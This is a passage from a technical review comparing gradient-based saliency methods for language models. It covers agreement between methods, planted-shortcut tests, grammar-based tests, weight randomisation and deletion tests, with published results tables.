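Kamp and colleagues are more willing to treat agreement as a sign of faithfulness. They argue that a result is more likely to be right if different methods reach it independently, just as replication supports a scientific finding. But they add that some methods correlate by design, which makes the argument very weak for gradient methods. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad with little noise both miss a saturated token, so their agreement on a low score comes from a shared error. Agreement between a gradient method and one that only removes words and records the output would be better evidence.

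Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This check measures plausibility, which is how well a method agrees with a person, instead of how well the methods agree with each other.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. The participants preferred KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another 32%, they said one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

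Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how well the explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure of 86% who rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore 12 people. The sample is small, but nobody in it described looking for the cause of the conflict.

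### Ruling out differences in set-up

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for deciding whether two methods disagree in substance. The first step is to confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. The second is to check that they use the same baseline and the same rule for what counts as an absent feature. The third is to estimate each method's error by comparing it with a run of the same method that uses more computation. The protocol calls for reporting a substantive disagreement only if all these checks pass.

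The protocol needs some changes for the three gradient methods. Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad have no baseline to match, and each method is defined by the inputs at which it evaluates the gradient. It also makes sense to estimate the errors before comparing baselines. If a new random seed changes the ranking as much as a new baseline does, one can't tell what effect the baseline had.

A good start is to test the code on a function with a known answer. If we replace the model with a fixed linear function of the embeddings and use a zero baseline, all three methods must give the same scores. Any difference means that the code has a bug or that the software multiplies the gradients by noisy embeddings.

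The next step is to use the same target score for the same token at the same position, with the same tokenisation. If one map splits "unloading" into two tokens and another shows it as a single word, the two tokens' scores must be merged. The merged score is the sum for dot products and the square root of the sum of the squares for L2 norms.

The maps also need the same token reduction. Saving the full gradient vectors, and not only the finished scores, makes it possible to change the reduction without running the model again. If a vanilla-gradient map reduced with norms disagrees with an Integrated Gradients map, but gradient times input agrees with Integrated Gradients, the reduction is the likely cause.

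Multiplying by the input can matter even more in maps averaged over many inputs, as a brain-imaging study shows. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predict children's cognitive test scores from brain scans. To find which measurements their networks use, they compute the signed gradient, input times gradient, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. They average each map over the children in the test set before taking absolute values.

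The networks receive standardised measurements, whose average in the training data is zero. Suppose a network were linear, with weight $w_j$ for measurement $j$, and let $\bar{x}_j$ be that measurement's average in the test set. The averaged gradient would be $w_j$, while both other methods would give $w_j \bar{x}_j$. They would therefore correlate perfectly with each other but not necessarily with the gradient. If two measurements have weights 3 and 1 and test averages 0.01 and 0.05, the gradient ranks the first higher, 3 to 1. The other two methods rank the second higher, 0.05 to 0.03, because its test average is further from zero. The real networks are not linear, but Rahman and colleagues warn that positive and negative attributions can cancel in their averages. Taking absolute values for each child before averaging would prevent this but would lose the direction of the effect.

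### Finding the cause of what remains

Once the set-ups match, the completeness check and a run with twice as many steps show whether Integrated Gradients is accurate enough. Rerunning SmoothGrad with a few new seeds shows whether it is too. The reruns also give a scale for judging agreement between the methods. If two SmoothGrad runs share only 70% of their top ten tokens, a 60% overlap with Integrated Gradients shows little disagreement. Shuffled scores give the lower end of the scale, as in the work of Kamp and colleagues.

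One can then vary the settings that define each method, one at a time. With very little noise, SmoothGrad should reproduce the vanilla gradient. As $\sigma$ grows, one notes the noise level at which two tokens swap ranks and whether the model still predicts the target token at that level. If they swap only after the model has stopped predicting the target, the new order is little evidence about the original sentence. For Integrated Gradients, one repeats the calculation with two or three reasonable baselines. If a token's rank depends on the baseline, one has to decide what the token should be compared with, since more computation won't settle that.

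The gradients that Integrated Gradients computes along its path also help trace a disagreement to its source. At each step, one takes the dot product of a token's gradient and the difference between the token's embedding and its baseline, then plots these values from baseline to input.

| Pattern along the path | Likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Large near the baseline, close to zero at the input | Saturation |
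| Repeated changes of sign | Fluctuating gradient |
| Steady growth towards the input | Interaction with other tokens, or curvature in the token's own effect |
| Roughly constant | None in this token, so look at the others |

In the three-token example, this plot shows saturation for A and a fluctuating gradient for C.

The third pattern needs another test, in which only this token moves along its path and the other tokens stay at their actual embeddings. For $x_1 x_2$, the slope is then constant, which shows that the growth came from the other token. For $x_1^2$, the slope still grows.

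With an all-zero baseline, the rescaling in the first layer of Llama and similar models can also produce the first pattern. It is safer to check that the pattern also appears with a different baseline before concluding that a token is saturated.

### When averaging the maps makes sense

One shortcut is to average the conflicting maps. Rahman and colleagues rescale each of their three maps to run from 0 to 1, then take the mean. Two of the three maps involve multiplication by the input, so that choice has two-thirds of the weight in the mean. They call the result a descriptive summary of related methods, not independent confirmation.

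The same recipe gives an odd result in the three-token example.

| Rescaled map | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.23 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Token B ranks first in the average, although it accounts for only a sixth of the target score and has a much smaller slope than C. The average measures neither sensitivity nor contribution. Averaging ranks instead of rescaled scores would not help, because it would still mix the two quantities.

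Averaging maps is defensible when they estimate the same quantity and differ only by random error. For example, the mean of five SmoothGrad runs with equal settings is a run with five times as many samples. Averaging Integrated Gradients over several baselines is also defensible if no baseline stands out. The averaged scores still have a clear meaning because they add up to the target score of the input minus the average target score of the baselines. Averages over several noise levels or target scores are harder to interpret. If the levels or targets give different rankings, showing the maps side by side is more informative.

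### What to report with a map

Much of this detective work is necessary only because published maps leave out their settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions. Applied to a language model, it looks like this:

| Item | What to state for a map of tokens |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Model version, predicted token, position and target score |
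| 2. Features and display | Tokenisation, merging of word fragments, absolute values, colour scale |
| 3. Baseline | The vector used, and any tokens left unchanged |
| 4. Absence or perturbation | What replaces a missing token, or the noise level $\sigma$ |
| 5. Path or sampling | Shape of the path and number of steps, or number of noisy copies |
| 6. Axioms | Which ones hold, for instance completeness |
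| 7. Approximation | Seeds, variation between runs, completeness error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the map changes when the model's weights are randomised |
| 9. Evaluation | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10. Known failures | For instance saturation, or inputs unlike any real text |

Token reduction has no item of its own and fits best under the second, with choices of display, although unlike a colour scale it can change the ranking of the tokens. For SmoothGrad, a report should give the typical size of an embedding coordinate alongside $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ is hard to interpret without it.

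A completed checklist can be short. For an example image classifier, Sarpong and Commey state the target (the logit of the predicted class), the baseline (a blurred copy of the image), the number of steps (200) and the integration error (below 1%, compared with a run of 2,000 steps), and cover the other items in a few more lines. They present the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard. The first five items and the seventh are the most useful for tracing a disagreement between two published maps, because they let a reader recompute both.

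## Tests in which the important words are known

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical developer who suspects that a BERT classifier associates certain names with good or bad film reviews. In a review sentence that mentions "eastwood", the L2 norm of the gradient gives the name the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a score in between. The four maps don't help the developer, because they disagree and the developer doesn't know how the classifier uses the name.

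Bastings and colleagues therefore train classifiers whose important words they have chosen themselves, and check which saliency methods find those words.

### Planting a shortcut

Text classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but may fail elsewhere. For example, some film review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues create such shortcuts deliberately. They invent tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, insert them at random positions in copies of real texts, and label each copy according to the inserted tokens.

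In the simplest version, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In the "token in context" version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the last two versions, Bastings and colleagues also insert one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the label, so that the model has to learn the combination.

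Two checks show whether the model follows the planted rule. On test sets where every text contains the shortcut, models trained on data containing the shortcut labeled at least 99.7% of the texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data labeled 50% correctly, so nothing else in those texts predicts the label.

These checks are convincing for the single-token rule but weaker for the other two. Every text in the test set for "token in context" contains the third token, so a model that checked only for #0 or #1 would also reach perfect accuracy. The training data discourage this, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out.

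The main measure is precision, the share of the inserted tokens that appear among the top $k$ scores, where $k$ is the number of inserted tokens that matter (one or two). A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go on average to find all of them. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDb and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. These are the precision figures for SST-2, with 100 steps for Integrated Gradients:

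| Scores | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean (logit) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, logit | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
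| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline, logit | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline, probability | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline, logit | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

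(The mask baseline is for BERT and the unknown-word baseline for the LSTM.)

Across the three datasets and three rules, the gradient norm's precision on BERT was at least 0.99 in seven of nine cases, and its lowest value was 0.87, on the long IMDb reviews. On the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens when the rule needed both. Gradient times input did far better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, but they did not test this.

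A method that did well on the single token could still do badly on harder rules. For the LSTM, gradient times input always found the single token, but its precision on IMDb fell to 0.35 for the token in context.

### What the settings changed

For plain gradients, precision was identical whether the target was the logit or the probability, for both norms and dot products, as the softmax algebra implies for a single input. The choice made a large difference for Integrated Gradients. On the toxicity data with a single token, the mask baseline gave BERT a precision of 0.69 with the logit and 0.27 with the probability. These classifiers have only one output, so their logit is the log-odds and does not have the weakness of a raw logit in a language model. This result is therefore a reason to prefer log-odds to probabilities when averaging gradients along a path.

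The baseline mattered for BERT too. With the logit as target, the mask baseline did as well as or better than the zero baseline in every combination of dataset and rule. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 noticeably improved precision only for the token-in-context rule with the mask baseline and the probability as target, for instance from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2.

With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases, for either target and either number of steps. Bastings and colleagues conclude from this that extra steps from zero make no difference. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. If the path shrinks the whole vector that BERT rescales, every point except zero gives the same prediction. For every token, the gradient at a fraction $\alpha$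 of the way from zero to the input is then $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at the input, so averaging the gradients can't change the ranking of the tokens.

If so, gradient times input would also have almost nothing to measure, because shortening a vector has no effect when the model restores its length. That would explain its poor results on BERT. A completeness check would help to test this explanation, since nearly all of the change in the target score would occur right next to zero, where evenly spaced steps miss it.

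The mean does poorly for a similar reason. BERT subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates before rescaling its vector, so raising all the coordinates by the same amount doesn't change the output. The slopes should therefore average exactly zero for every token, and the computed average is rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary, so the inserted token should rank first about half the time and last about half the time.

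The results on SST-2 fit this well. The mean of the logit's gradient ranked the single token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's mean rank was 12, slightly worse than the 11 for random scores. This also supports the suspicion about the study by Atanasova and colleagues, in which the "mean" of BERT's gradients did as well as the L2 norm, that this "mean" was actually taken over the gradients' absolute values.

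Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output, and their test supports this advice. They did not test SmoothGrad.

### Nouns that agree with a verb or pronoun

Ding and Koehn tested all three gradient methods on language models, using grammar to decide which words should matter. They trained an LSTM, a QRNN (a recurrent network that relies heavily on convolutions) and a Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the models a text up to a verb that must agree in number with its subject, or a pronoun that must agree in gender with a person mentioned earlier.

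In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next verb should be plural. Ding and Koehn call the plural noun "companies" a cue and the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" attractors. If the model predicts a plural verb, a saliency map passes when a cue scores higher than every attractor. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the map passes when an attractor scores higher than every cue.

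The choice of a verb depends on its meaning as well as its number. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes the next verb plural, but "polling station" helps make it "vote" rather than "sing". To separate the two, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's last layer with a probe, a new layer that predicts only a tag such as "plural" or "singular", and trained only the probe. The saliency map then explains the tag, so it should mostly leave out evidence about meaning. But the original model never made this decision in this form, and its own output layer may use the same information differently.

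They used the dot product as the token reduction, 30 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 100 steps for Integrated Gradients. Their number-agreement examples came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text (1,448 cases), and Syneval, a set of sentences built from templates (6,280 cases). The gender examples came from the documents of CoNLL-2012 (586 cases) and from the template sentences of Winobias (1,000 cases). The table shows the share of cases each method passed:

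| Model | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Vanilla gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN | Vanilla gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
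| Transformer | Vanilla gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Random scores would pass about half the cases. On the Penn Treebank, the random rate is 0.546 when the model predicts the right number and 0.454 when it predicts the wrong one. The overall random rate for the Transformer is about 0.54, so the vanilla gradient's 0.551 is hardly better than chance. SmoothGrad was best for the Transformer on all four datasets, while Integrated Gradients was usually best for the QRNN.

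Several vanilla-gradient results are well below chance, so the scores do distinguish the cue from the attractor but usually rank the attractor higher. Each sentence in Syneval and Winobias has exactly one cue and one attractor, so reversing every score would turn a pass into a failure and vice versa. The QRNN's 0.242 on Winobias would become 0.758, close to SmoothGrad's 0.790.

The test is lenient because it accepts any noun with the right number or gender as a cue. One sentence begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", and a smaller version of the Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. All three methods passed by giving the highest score to a singular noun other than the subject, "fact", so that noun must be "recovery". Either the model used the wrong noun and still got the right answer, or all three maps are wrong. The test can't show which,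 so it measures plausibility, as Ding and Koehn say.

### Why the norm wins one test and loses the other

With a vector norm instead of the dot product, SmoothGrad's advantage on the Penn Treebank disappears:

| Model | Vanilla, dot product | Vanilla, norm | SmoothGrad, dot product | SmoothGrad, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.452 | 0.683 | 0.780 | 0.543 |
| QRNN | 0.463 | 0.630 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
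| Transformer | 0.551 | 0.604 | 0.842 | 0.592 |

Ding and Koehn point out that their test depends on the sign of the scores, which a norm discards. An attractor may affect the prediction as much as a cue does, but should push it towards the other tag.

When there are only two possible tags, any change that makes "plural" more probable makes "singular" less probable by the same amount. The two probabilities therefore have opposite gradients with equal norms, so the norm map is the same whichever tag it is meant to explain.

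On Syneval with the LSTM, for example, SmoothGrad with the norm passed 27.1% of cases when the model predicted the right grammatical number and 95.9% when it predicted the wrong one. The attractor had the larger norm in most cases of both kinds. A rule that always picks the nearest noun gives a similar pattern, 14.0% and 86.0%, so the norm seems largely to have favoured nearby nouns.

In the shortcut test, by contrast, the inserted tokens determine the label and the other words should hardly matter. A method only has to separate the words that matter from those that don't, which it can do with a norm, whereas finding which words favour "are" over "is" requires signed scores. This difference largely explains why Bastings and colleagues recommend the norm for BERT while Ding and Koehn abandoned it for language models.

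The tests also differ in how they establish which words are important. Bastings and colleagues changed the training data and checked that the model had learned the rule, whereas Ding and Koehn relied on English grammar. Bastings and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for treating human reasoning, gradients or substitute models as ground truth, and note that these evaluations led to conflicting recommendations. They have stronger evidence for which words are important in their own tests, but an invented token that determines the label by itself is a much simpler cue than the subject of a long sentence.

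### Small changes to the text, and a smaller model

Ding and Koehn's second test is meant to measure faithfulness. It replaces nouns with others of the same number or gender and checks whether the map stays the same. For example, the scores for predicting "she" should be distributed the same way in "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because". They measure this with the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the sets differ only in scale or by a constant.

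The third test keeps the text and changes the model. Ding and Koehn trained a smaller model to imitate each original, a procedure called distillation, and compared the maps of the two models. The table gives the average correlations in both tests for cases in which the model predicted the right number:

| Model | Method | New nouns (Syneval) | Distilled model (Penn Treebank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Vanilla gradient | 0.532 | 0.325 |
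| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.736 | 0.548 |
| QRNN | Vanilla gradient | 0.226 | 0.208 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.043 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.448 | 0.259 |
| Transformer | Vanilla gradient | 0.367 | 0.160 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.584 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.239 |

SmoothGrad again did best for the Transformer, but it did worse than the vanilla gradient in both columns for the LSTM and the QRNN. The LSTM's SmoothGrad maps had passed 95% of the plausibility cases on Syneval, so a method can usually pick the right noun even when its scores for the other words fluctuate.

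Consistency is a limited test of faithfulness. A useless method that always gave the second word the highest score, regardless of the model, would reach a perfect correlation in both tests. SmoothGrad might also have an advantage, because averaging over a wide neighbourhood tends to make the maps of similar inputs more alike, but its poor results for the LSTM and the QRNN show that this is not enough. A low correlation can also occur because the model may have learned something about "nun" that does not apply to "woman", in which case the maps should differ.

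The distilled model raises a harder problem, because the test assumes that a model trained to imitate another reaches its predictions in much the same way. This is at least possible for the LSTM and the QRNN, which lost only one layer. The Transformer went from 16 layers to 4 and lost 61% of its parameters, so any computation that needs more than four layers in sequence has to work differently in the distilled model.

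The copy also predicted words less well than the original. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 24.92, compared with 17.97 for the original. A model of the copy's size trained without distillation had a perplexity of 28.96, so distillation closed little more than a third of the gap to the original.

The maps of the smaller models were sometimes much better than those of the originals. With Integrated Gradients, the QRNN's plausibility on Syneval rose from 0.797 to 0.981, and its consistency when nouns were replaced rose from 0.448 to 0.733. The smaller models may have made their decisions more simply, in which case a faithful method should give different maps for the two models. The high correlation for SmoothGrad on the Transformer is mildly encouraging, but the low correlations for the other methods don't prove those methods unfaithful.

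### Randomised weights and new starting points

Changing the model can also test whether a map depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such a test for image classifiers in 2018. They compared, mostly by eye, saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks with random weights. If the two maps look the same, they can't be showing anything the network learned in training. They may be showing the outlines of objects in the image, for instance.

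Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, adapted the idea to text. They used four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each), added new layers on top and trained the models on four classification tasks. For each encoder and task, they trained a second model that differed only in the random starting weights of the added layers. They also made an "untrained" model by replacing the first model's added layers with random ones.

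They reduced the gradients with the L2 norm and took the top 25% of tokens from each map. The overlap is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one, averaged over the 16 combinations of encoder and task:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
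| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. Ideally, the figure in the first column would be high and the one in the second low, but only KernelSHAP comes close. The trained model's vanilla gradient map was as similar to the untrained model's map as to that of another trained model that made the same prediction.

The two columns are not a fair comparison, because the untrained model kept the first model's encoder, which does most of the computation. Only the layers above it were random. By the chain rule, a token's gradient is the gradient at the encoder's output, carried back through the encoder. If the encoder passes on a strong signal from a token, that token is likely to get a large gradient norm whatever the layers above do. The gradient maps may therefore have reflected the encoder accurately. But they would still mislead a user who wants to know what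 decided the classification, because the random layers had learned nothing about the task.

Zafar and colleagues also regard the first column as a failure. They call the two trained models almost functionally equivalent because the models agreed on the vast majority of predictions. They then invoke implementation invariance, the axiom that identical functions should get identical scores. But the axiom doesn't apply to these models, because two classifiers can choose the same label for nearly every text and still respond very differently to changes in the embeddings.

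Zafar and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation, which is that a review may praise a film in several places, so two models can make the same prediction from different words. An overlap of 68% means that each map shares about 81% of its top tokens with the other. That doesn't seem especially low for two separately trained models, but it is a reason not to treat the top tokens as a property of the text.

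Randomising the encoder's weights as well would test the gradient methods more directly. Zafar and colleagues leave a related experiment, in which the pretrained embedding models are randomised, to future work. Failing such a test makes a method suspect, but passing is only weak evidence that the method is right, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about both the original and the randomised model.

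### Planted answers in newer and larger models

All these results come from models that are small by today's standards. Ding and Koehn's Transformer has 247 million parameters and BERT has 109 million. When Ding and Koehn varied the size of their Transformers, Integrated Gradients tended to do better on the Penn Treebank in deeper models and SmoothGrad in shallower ones, but the trends were noisy and depended on the dataset. They warn against assuming that a result for one configuration holds for another, even within the same architecture.

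Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2, a decoder from 2019. They put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones. These reviews made up about 0.3% of the training data. The model learned to use the names without relying on them completely. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews.

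They then put either the bad actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and checked whether the bad actor's name got larger scores. Integrated Gradients separated the two kinds of name less well than both LIME and Eshuijs and colleagues' own method, which traces the output of particular attention heads back to the tokens. Their method had an advantage because they designed it after finding the heads that process this shortcut. The test also compares scores between texts, so a method's scores must be on a consistent scale across texts as well as rank the words well within each one. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad.

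Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran a test on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* Each prompt contains a list of examples and a question. All but one of the examples fit two different rules, and the remaining one shows which is right.

For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean adding two letters or doubling them. Then "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", so the rule must be to add two, and "i" becomes "iii". A saliency method should give the "vvv" example a high score. Ye and colleagues trained the models on each task, then kept only the questions the models answered correctly. They added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked first, or at least in the top two.

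Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm of the vanilla gradient usually did best, and Integrated Gradients did worst on all six tasks. The norm's success fits the pattern from BERT, because these tasks also require a method to pick out one relevant item, and signs are of little use for that. But no gradient method was reliable. On three tasks with words and sentences, every method had trouble, and gradient methods tended to do worse in larger models. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the accuracy of gradient methods held steady or improved as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100, even though random guessing became less likely to succeed.

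Ye and colleagues suggest that the points between a zero baseline and the prompt no longer represent the same task, so the gradients there may not concern the rule. The rescaling in the first layer of such models may make this worse by concentrating much of the change near zero. The comparison was also uneven, because they used the norm, gradient times input and erasure to explain the probability of the right answer minus that of the answer under the other rule, but used Integrated Gradients to explain the right answer's probability alone. Replacing the zero baseline with padding made the results of Integrated Gradients worse in the one model they tried, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

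This test also omits SmoothGrad. *GrAInS* compared all three methods on large language models and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable, but it used them to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour and had no planted answer to check them against.

The best method overall in Ye and colleagues' test was erasure, which hides one example at a time from the model and measures the drop in the answer's probability. But erasure often missed the decisive example. When Ye and colleagues left that example out, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters defaulted to one of the two possible rules. On a task where the answer was either the letter in a fixed position or the odd letter out, it got 98.0% of the questions right when position was the correct rule and 0.5% when the odd letter was. The model therefore needed the decisive example only when its default rule was wrong, which explains why erasure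 often missed that example and casts doubt on the test.

The default answer was right for about half the questions. For those, the planted example made almost no difference, so a faithful method would rank it first only by chance, about a tenth of the time. A perfect method would therefore rank the example first in about 55% of all cases, and erasure did so in 56.0%. On such tasks, a gradient method with an accuracy of 50% might be nearly as good as possible, and an accuracy of 90% would be suspicious. Ye and colleagues could fix this by counting only the questions for which removing the example changes the model's answer.

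## Deletion tests and results on current large language models

Researchers can rarely build a known correct attribution into a large language model, so most recent comparisons of saliency methods rely on deletion tests. A deletion test removes tokens from the text, from highest score to lowest, and records how the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change sharply after the first few removals.

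### The curve and the area under it

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.80 after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". Map 1 ranks "companies" first, then "Europe", then "expand". Map 2 ranks "Europe" first, then "expand", then "companies". Both maps put the other four words in the same order. With invented probabilities, the deletion curves could look like this:

| Words deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
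|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Map 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If we join the points by straight lines and let the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve for map 1 is

$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{0.80}{2} + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.10 + \frac{0.10}{2}\right) = 0.20$$

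The area for map 2 is 0.32, so map 1 does better. The curves differ only in the first two steps, because after the third deletion the same words are missing in both cases.

Papers use different metrics for deletion tests. Some report the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Others report how much the probability drops or how often the predicted label flips, where higher is better. Some tests run in reverse, adding the top-scoring tokens to an empty text.

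### Broken sentences and the choice of filler

Without "companies" and "expand", the example reads "U.S. wanting to in Europe". If the model no longer predicts "are", the deletion may have removed the evidence for a plural verb, or the model may be reacting to a broken sentence unlike those it was trained on. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros keeps the other words in place, but the resulting input is still unnatural.

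*Jacobian Scopes* runs its deletion test once with zeros as the filler and once with a padding token, which shows how much the filler can matter. The table gives the change in the correct token's log-probability, summarised over deletions of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, for 1,000 passages that require long-range context. More negative values are better.

| Scores | Llama 3B, zeros | Llama 3B, padding | Gemma 1B, zeros | Gemma 1B, padding |
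|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | −1.16 | −1.35 | −1.64 | −0.80 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.32 | −1.56 | −0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.69 | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| Random | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.42 | −0.63 |

For Llama, the choice of filler doesn't change the order of the methods. For Gemma, Integrated Gradients is far behind the other two methods with zeros but level with them with padding. On translations with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, Integrated Gradients does better than gradient times input with zeros, but the two are nearly equal with padding (−0.42 and −0.43).

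All the scores in this test are L2 norms, so Integrated Gradients does not satisfy completeness here. For "gradient times input", the paper multiplies each slope by the matching embedding coordinate and takes the norm of the products instead of summing them into a dot product. With zeros as filler, the vanilla gradient beats this version in six of the twelve model-dataset combinations and loses in the other six, mostly by small margins.

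The paper traces the weakness of Integrated Gradients partly to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens regardless of what they are. One hundredth of the way along the path from zero to the input, gradients are large and almost entirely on the earliest tokens. In one example, the vanilla-gradient map visibly links the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia", but early tokens dominate the Integrated Gradients map.

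### Scores that ignore the target token

The paper's own contribution is a family of gradient norms. Let $y$ be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a chosen direction $v$, the score is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

If $v$ is the unembedding row of the target token, this is the norm of the vanilla gradient of the target's logit, which the paper renames Semantic Scope. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in $y$ most alters the whole probability distribution. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, since a longer $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident. Each of the three methods takes one backward pass.

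In the test with zeros, Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly beat both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won the translation test on the larger Gemma. The researchers were testing their own methods. For each combination, they used the same results to pick the best of the three Scopes and the better of the two older methods, and then to test the difference for significance. This gives the Scopes a small advantage because there were more of them to pick from.

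Scores that don't depend on the target do surprisingly well on a test of the target's probability. The paper's explanation is that the tokens that shift the model's whole output distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on. If so, deletion tests mostly reward finding tokens that the model needs to predict anything sensible, and they are weak evidence that a map can explain why the model wrote "are" rather than "is".

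### When higher scores keep more of the text

Some researchers use soft deletion to damage the text less abruptly. They scale each token's score to between 0 and 1, use it as the probability of keeping or dropping the token, and replace the embeddings of dropped tokens with zeros. In the keep test, the score is the token's chance of staying, so high-scoring tokens tend to stay and the prediction should change little. In the removal test, the score is the token's chance of being dropped, so the prediction should change a lot.

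Write $D$ for the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original and the damaged text, and $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero. The results are

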